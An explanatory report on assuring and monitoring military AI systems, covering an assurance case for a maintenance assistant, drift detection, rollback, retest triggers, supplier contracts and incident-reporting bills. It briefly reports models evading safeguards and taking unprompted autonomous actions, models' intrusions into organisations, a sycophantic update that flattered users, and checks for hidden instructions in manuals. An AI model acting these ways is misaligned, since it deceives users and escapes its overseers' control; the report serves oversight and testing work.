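A known weakness of assurance cases is that people who must argue for a system tend to look for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had missed the danger. An army should therefore assign at least one reviewer to find the weakest step in the argument.

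### One claim about the maintenance assistant

Suppose the army wants to establish this claim:

> When trained mechanics use RepairGuide 2.3 with the listed manuals, no more than one torque question in 1,000 will end with a wrongly tightened bolt.

The argument has four steps:

| Step | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics use the version that the army tested | The hashes of the models, adapter, prompt and index match the record | Someone may update a file after the check |
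| The manuals give the right settings | Engineers checked a sample of pages | The sample may have missed an error |
| The assistant gives a wrong setting less than 1% of the time | It made no mistakes on 299 independent torque questions | The questions may not represent every unit |
| Mechanics catch at least 90% of wrong settings | They caught 18 of 20 that testers planted | They knew that testers were watching |

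If the last two steps hold, fewer than 1% of answers are wrong and the mechanics miss no more than a tenth of those, which gives the required one in 1,000. But 20 planted errors are too few to support the last step. The mechanics caught 90% of them, yet at 95% confidence their true detection rate could be as low as 72%. If the brigade asks 4,000 torque questions a month and 1% of the answers are wrong, mechanics who catch 72% of the errors would miss about 11 a month instead of four. The real number is probably lower because both rates are pessimistic, but the army has not shown that its claim is true.

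The army could plant more errors on a training vehicle that nobody will drive. Mechanics would have to catch all 29 of 29 planted errors to show, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90%. The army could also ask Harrow to display the manual page beside every setting, which would make errors easier to spot. The cheapest solution is to narrow the claim and not use the assistant for bolts whose failure could kill someone.

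### Writing down the limits

The acceptance decision should record that choice. It could be quite short:

> The army accepts RepairGuide 2.3, with the files listed in the attached record, for trained mechanics working on the vehicles in the attached list. Mechanics may not use it for brakes or wheels. They must open the cited page before tightening any other bolts. This acceptance ends on 30 June 2027, or earlier if a change on the attached list of changes occurs. The brigade commander accepts the remaining risk.

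Each limit corresponds to a gap in the evidence, so the army can lift it when new tests fill the gap. As with the ordering agent's price limit, software should enforce these limits where it can, for example with a filter that blocks questions about brakes.

The person who signs off on a system should be responsible for the people exposed to the risk. A programme manager whose schedule depends on approval is a poor choice. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require an official at or above the level of under secretary to approve a system in writing for the highest-stakes uses, such as lethal targeting. That official would first have to ensure that the department had tested the system, documented its failure modes and set up fallback procedures, logs and continuous monitoring.

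### Detecting drift

The decision to accept a system depends on conditions that may change. In its manual on operational testing, the Department of Defense requires test organisations to enable prompt detection of data drift and to support monitoring of fielded systems, for example with automatic alerts and the means to switch a system off or return to an earlier version. The manual excludes generative AI, so these duties apply to Harrow's crack detector but not to its maintenance assistant, though an army would be wise to follow them for both.

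A change in the incoming data is the easier kind of drift to measure. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of each type of input now with its share in the test:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 80% of the test photographs showed an older truck and 20% a newer one, but workshops now photograph equal numbers of each. The index is 0.141 + 0.275, or about 0.42. Analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. The old test therefore represents the detector's current work less well, though the detector hasn't necessarily become worse.

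To tell whether the detector has become worse, the army needs correct answers to compare with its results. Mechanics could dye-test a random sample of the arms that the detector passes, but missed cracks are rare. If 5% of all arms are cracked, about three in every 1,000 passed arms have a crack when the detector's recall is 95%, as it was in testing, and about 12 do if its recall falls to 80%. A workshop that dye-tests 100 passed arms a month could take a long time to notice the change.

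It would be quicker to keep 60 arms with known cracks and photograph them every month under current conditions. A detector with 95% recall would miss about three each month. If the army sets an alert at eight or more misses, and the results are independent, a detector that still has 95% recall will trigger it about one month in 100. A detector whose recall has fallen to 80% will trigger it more than nine months in ten. The army must withhold these photographs from Harrow, as it must the independent test data.

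### Returning to an earlier version

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act. The simplest response is to restore the previous version. The weights, adapter, prompt, filters and serving software affect one another, so the army should store them as a set with their hashes. It should also practise restoring them, because an untested restore could fail when the army needs it.

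Restoring everything can also bring back old problems. If the maintenance assistant starts giving bad answers after an update, the army may want the old model but not the old manuals, which lack the latest corrections. The older serving software may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed.

The manual also mentions safer modes. The maintenance assistant could stop writing answers and display only the manual pages its search finds. Mechanics would lose some convenience but could keep working while engineers look for the fault.

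### Deciding which changes call for new tests

The programme manager must write down the criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. The manual doesn't supply them, so each programme has to choose its own. Kapusta and colleagues suggest assessing a system again at regular intervals, after major changes, and after anyone identifies an unanticipated risk.

For the maintenance assistant, the army could classify changes like this:

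| Change | What to reopen in the record | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the base model | Name, version, hash, licence and lineage, including any barred suppliers | Everything, including a trial with mechanics |
| New fine-tuning | The adapter's hash, its dataset and how Harrow processed the data | The full question set, refusals of unsafe requests, and every answer that differs from the old adapter's |
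| New prompt or filter | Version and hash of the prompt or rules | The full question set; adversarial tests if the filter is looser |
| New manuals or another data source | Source, sensitivity, and the date and hash of the index | Searches in both old and new manuals, including for hidden instructions |
| New tool permission | Permissions and connected services | A staged trial in a separate copy of the system |
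| New serving software or chips | Component versions and hashes | A sample of questions, plus speed |
| New users or a new use | The intended use and the limits on it | The level of risk, then a trial with the new users |

A change of users is easy to overlook because every file and hash stays the same. If the army gives the assistant to reservists who repair vehicles two days a month, they may be less likely than full-time mechanics to notice a wrong setting. The argument for accepting the assistant depended on mechanics noticing such errors.

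Adding data can also change the answers to questions about existing material. If Harrow adds 40 manuals for a similar truck, the search may start returning the new truck's pages for questions about the old one. Testers would miss this problem if they asked only about the new truck.

A trigger that compares each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline. Suppose the army orders a full test whenever accuracy falls by more than two percentage points from one version to the next. Harrow could release six updates that each lose one point and never trigger a test. The army should compare each release with the last version it fully tested, and set a date for the next full test even if nothing seems to have changed.

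These rules cover authorised changes. If a prompt, filter or manual changes and nobody knows why, the army should treat it as a possible attack. Gillibrand's bill similarly counts unauthorised changes to prompts, filters, document collections and update mechanisms as reportable incidents.

### When the supplier changes a hosted model

Harrow's model changes only when someone replaces a file. Tidewell, which sends its questions to Northlake's servers, may not know when its model changes.

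Such changes can be large. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. A maintenance assistant with that fault might confirm a wrong torque setting suggested by a mechanic.

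Tidewell can look for changes by asking the model the same 100 questions every day. It should track the share of acceptable answers rather than their wording, because a language model's wording varies even when the model hasn't changed. The test would reveal a broad decline, but not a fault that affects only questions outside the set.

The contract can do more. The manual's list of terms for testers covers access to data, models and documents but does not mention notice of updates, so the contracting officer has to add it:

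| Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Northlake keeps a named version available for a fixed period, such as a year | A new model replacing the one that the army tested |
| Northlake gives 60 days' notice before it retires that version, and offers the new one for testing at once | A rushed test, or no test |
| Notice also covers Northlake's own prompts, filters and compression | A change in behaviour under the same version name |
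| Every answer comes with a version identifier, which Tidewell logs | Uncertainty about which model gave a bad answer |
| Northlake may make urgent security repairs immediately but must report them within 24 hours | A choice between a known security flaw and an unannounced change |
| The army may suspend use without penalty until the new version passes | Pressure to accept an untested model |

Tidewell needs matching terms in its own agreement with Northlake, or it will promise something it can't deliver. Northlake may object that old versions occupy expensive chips and can contain known flaws. Those are fair reasons to limit how long old versions stay available, but not to replace a model without notice. If Northlake won't agree to any of these terms, the army can restrict Tidewell's assistant to uses where a wrong answer does little harm, or buy a product whose weights it can keep.

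### Reporting incidents

Monitoring can reveal faults in an army's own system, but the army also needs to hear about faults that the model's developer or another customer has found. Congress considered two quite different ways of arranging this in 2026.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October. It concentrates on large suppliers. As Vincent reports, it would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. The companies would have to:

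- describe their security measures, and who has access to model weights and training
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material

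Banks presented the bill mainly as protection against spies and insiders. Gillibrand was concerned more broadly that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place".

A company could put off the seven-day deadline by spending months deciding whether an issue is material. Gillibrand's June bill leaves less room for delay, because the deadline would run from when a company discovers behaviour that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material. Neither version would make a company look for problems, and Anthropic found its models' intrusions into real organisations only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records.

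The other proposal is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026. It would set up a central programme for incidents involving AI anywhere in the department. These would include cases where a system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or seriously degrades a mission, as well as near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

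An official would decide whether each incident needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response, which could include new tests or restrictions on use. For incidents in the most serious category, the department would need a written plan and would have to confirm that any protective measures in it were in place before continuing to use the system. The department would not be allowed to punish service members, civilian staff, contractors or subcontractors for reporting problems in good faith.

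The House programme would be more useful for the maintenance assistant. If a mechanic notices a dangerous torque setting just before tightening a bolt, that is a near miss under the House definition. The department would probably not hear about it under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, because Harrow's contract is too small and a wrong answer may not count as a security problem. But the House programme depends on people inside the department noticing a problem, and a model's developer may know about one before any user does. The two proposals would work better together. Neither was law on 8 December 2026, when the FY2027 defence bill was still awaiting passage.

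Gillibrand's June bill is a good model for what an army could require in a report when it writes reporting duties into its own contracts: what happened and when, which version was affected, how the problem could affect missions, and what the company has done about it. The contract should also require the supplier to keep its logs, because investigators may need records from weeks before anyone noticed the fault.

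### Whether anyone can do the testing

All this requires people to run the tests and read the results. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual on testing AI. The order would reduce the office from 94 people in post to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Scanlon reports that the office sent six separate layoff notices between June and October. It had 45 positions by September.

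GAO counted authorised civilian posts instead of people in post, which makes the fall larger. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter of 12 August to Hegseth, from members of both armed services committees, that cites GAO's figures:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

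The last row is a simple division that leaves out military staff, but it may help explain why GAO found the remaining staff overworked. The order also ended support from a non-profit institute that managed the office's test data. For about two months, staff had no access to the central collection of that data.

The cuts matter even to programmes that the office never oversaw. The AI manual needs to be extended to language models, and the office responsible for it now has far fewer people. By 31 July 2026 the department had also removed from its website the office's annual reports, which smaller programmes could use to learn how similar systems had failed.

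Congress gave the office its independence because the military services have reasons to want good results. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Congress put the office in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. The cuts mainly weakened the outside check on testing, which the services' own operational test agencies still carry out.

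### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth argued that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to soldiers. The order projected savings of $300 million a year. Sources outside the department partly supported his argument. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing independent oversight.

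The department's January 2026 AI strategy followed the same reasoning, with a 30-day target for new models and a Barrier Removal Board. Defence officials say that AI must help American forces make decisions faster than their opponents. Delay also does harm that doesn't appear in a test report. While the army spends a year approving an assistant, mechanics keep making mistakes with paper manuals, and by then the approved model may be worse than one any civilian can use.

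Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that the department had to clear away many of the old barriers, but object that it did not replace them with enough capacity to evaluate models. The May agreements raised the number of leading AI suppliers on the department's most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in test facilities and staff. The June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, made assurance one of its four main aims but did not assign the work to an office or direct money to it. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

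They argue that haste can even slow adoption, because soldiers stop trusting a model whose failures nobody has studied. They cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so its figures are a poor guide to models of late 2026, but the range shows that judging every model by one score would be misleading.

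Several senators have asked whether untested or poorly managed AI has already caused harm. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that in September Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate two reported failures. In one, a targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. In the other, false information that AI may have invented reportedly contributed to an interdiction operation that the military then called off. The senators' material does not independently establish either account. If the first is correct, testing the model before release might not have prevented the failure, because the fault was in the map data. A dated record of that data and an alert for old maps would have been more relevant safeguards.

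Outsiders can't easily judge how well the department manages these risks. In July the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published another letter to Hegseth, complaining that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms of its agreements with the eight companies. It is therefore unclear whether those agreements contain the notice and testing terms that a buyer of hosted models needs.

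The department could test faster without testing less. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for the department's test policies, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short rounds. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter, the department had not yet addressed any of them. The House draft also combines speed with some control. It would set a 30-day goal for putting new models on department-wide platforms, but would require compliance with existing test rules and a registry of model versions and performance.

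A small programme can't wait for this dispute to end. When it signs the contract, it can set aside money for later tests. It can also automate its question set, so that checking a new model takes days instead of months. If it doesn't have the staff to test an update, it can keep the version it accepted, unless that version has a serious security flaw. If it can't keep the old version, it should limit the new one to tasks where mechanics can easily catch a mistake.
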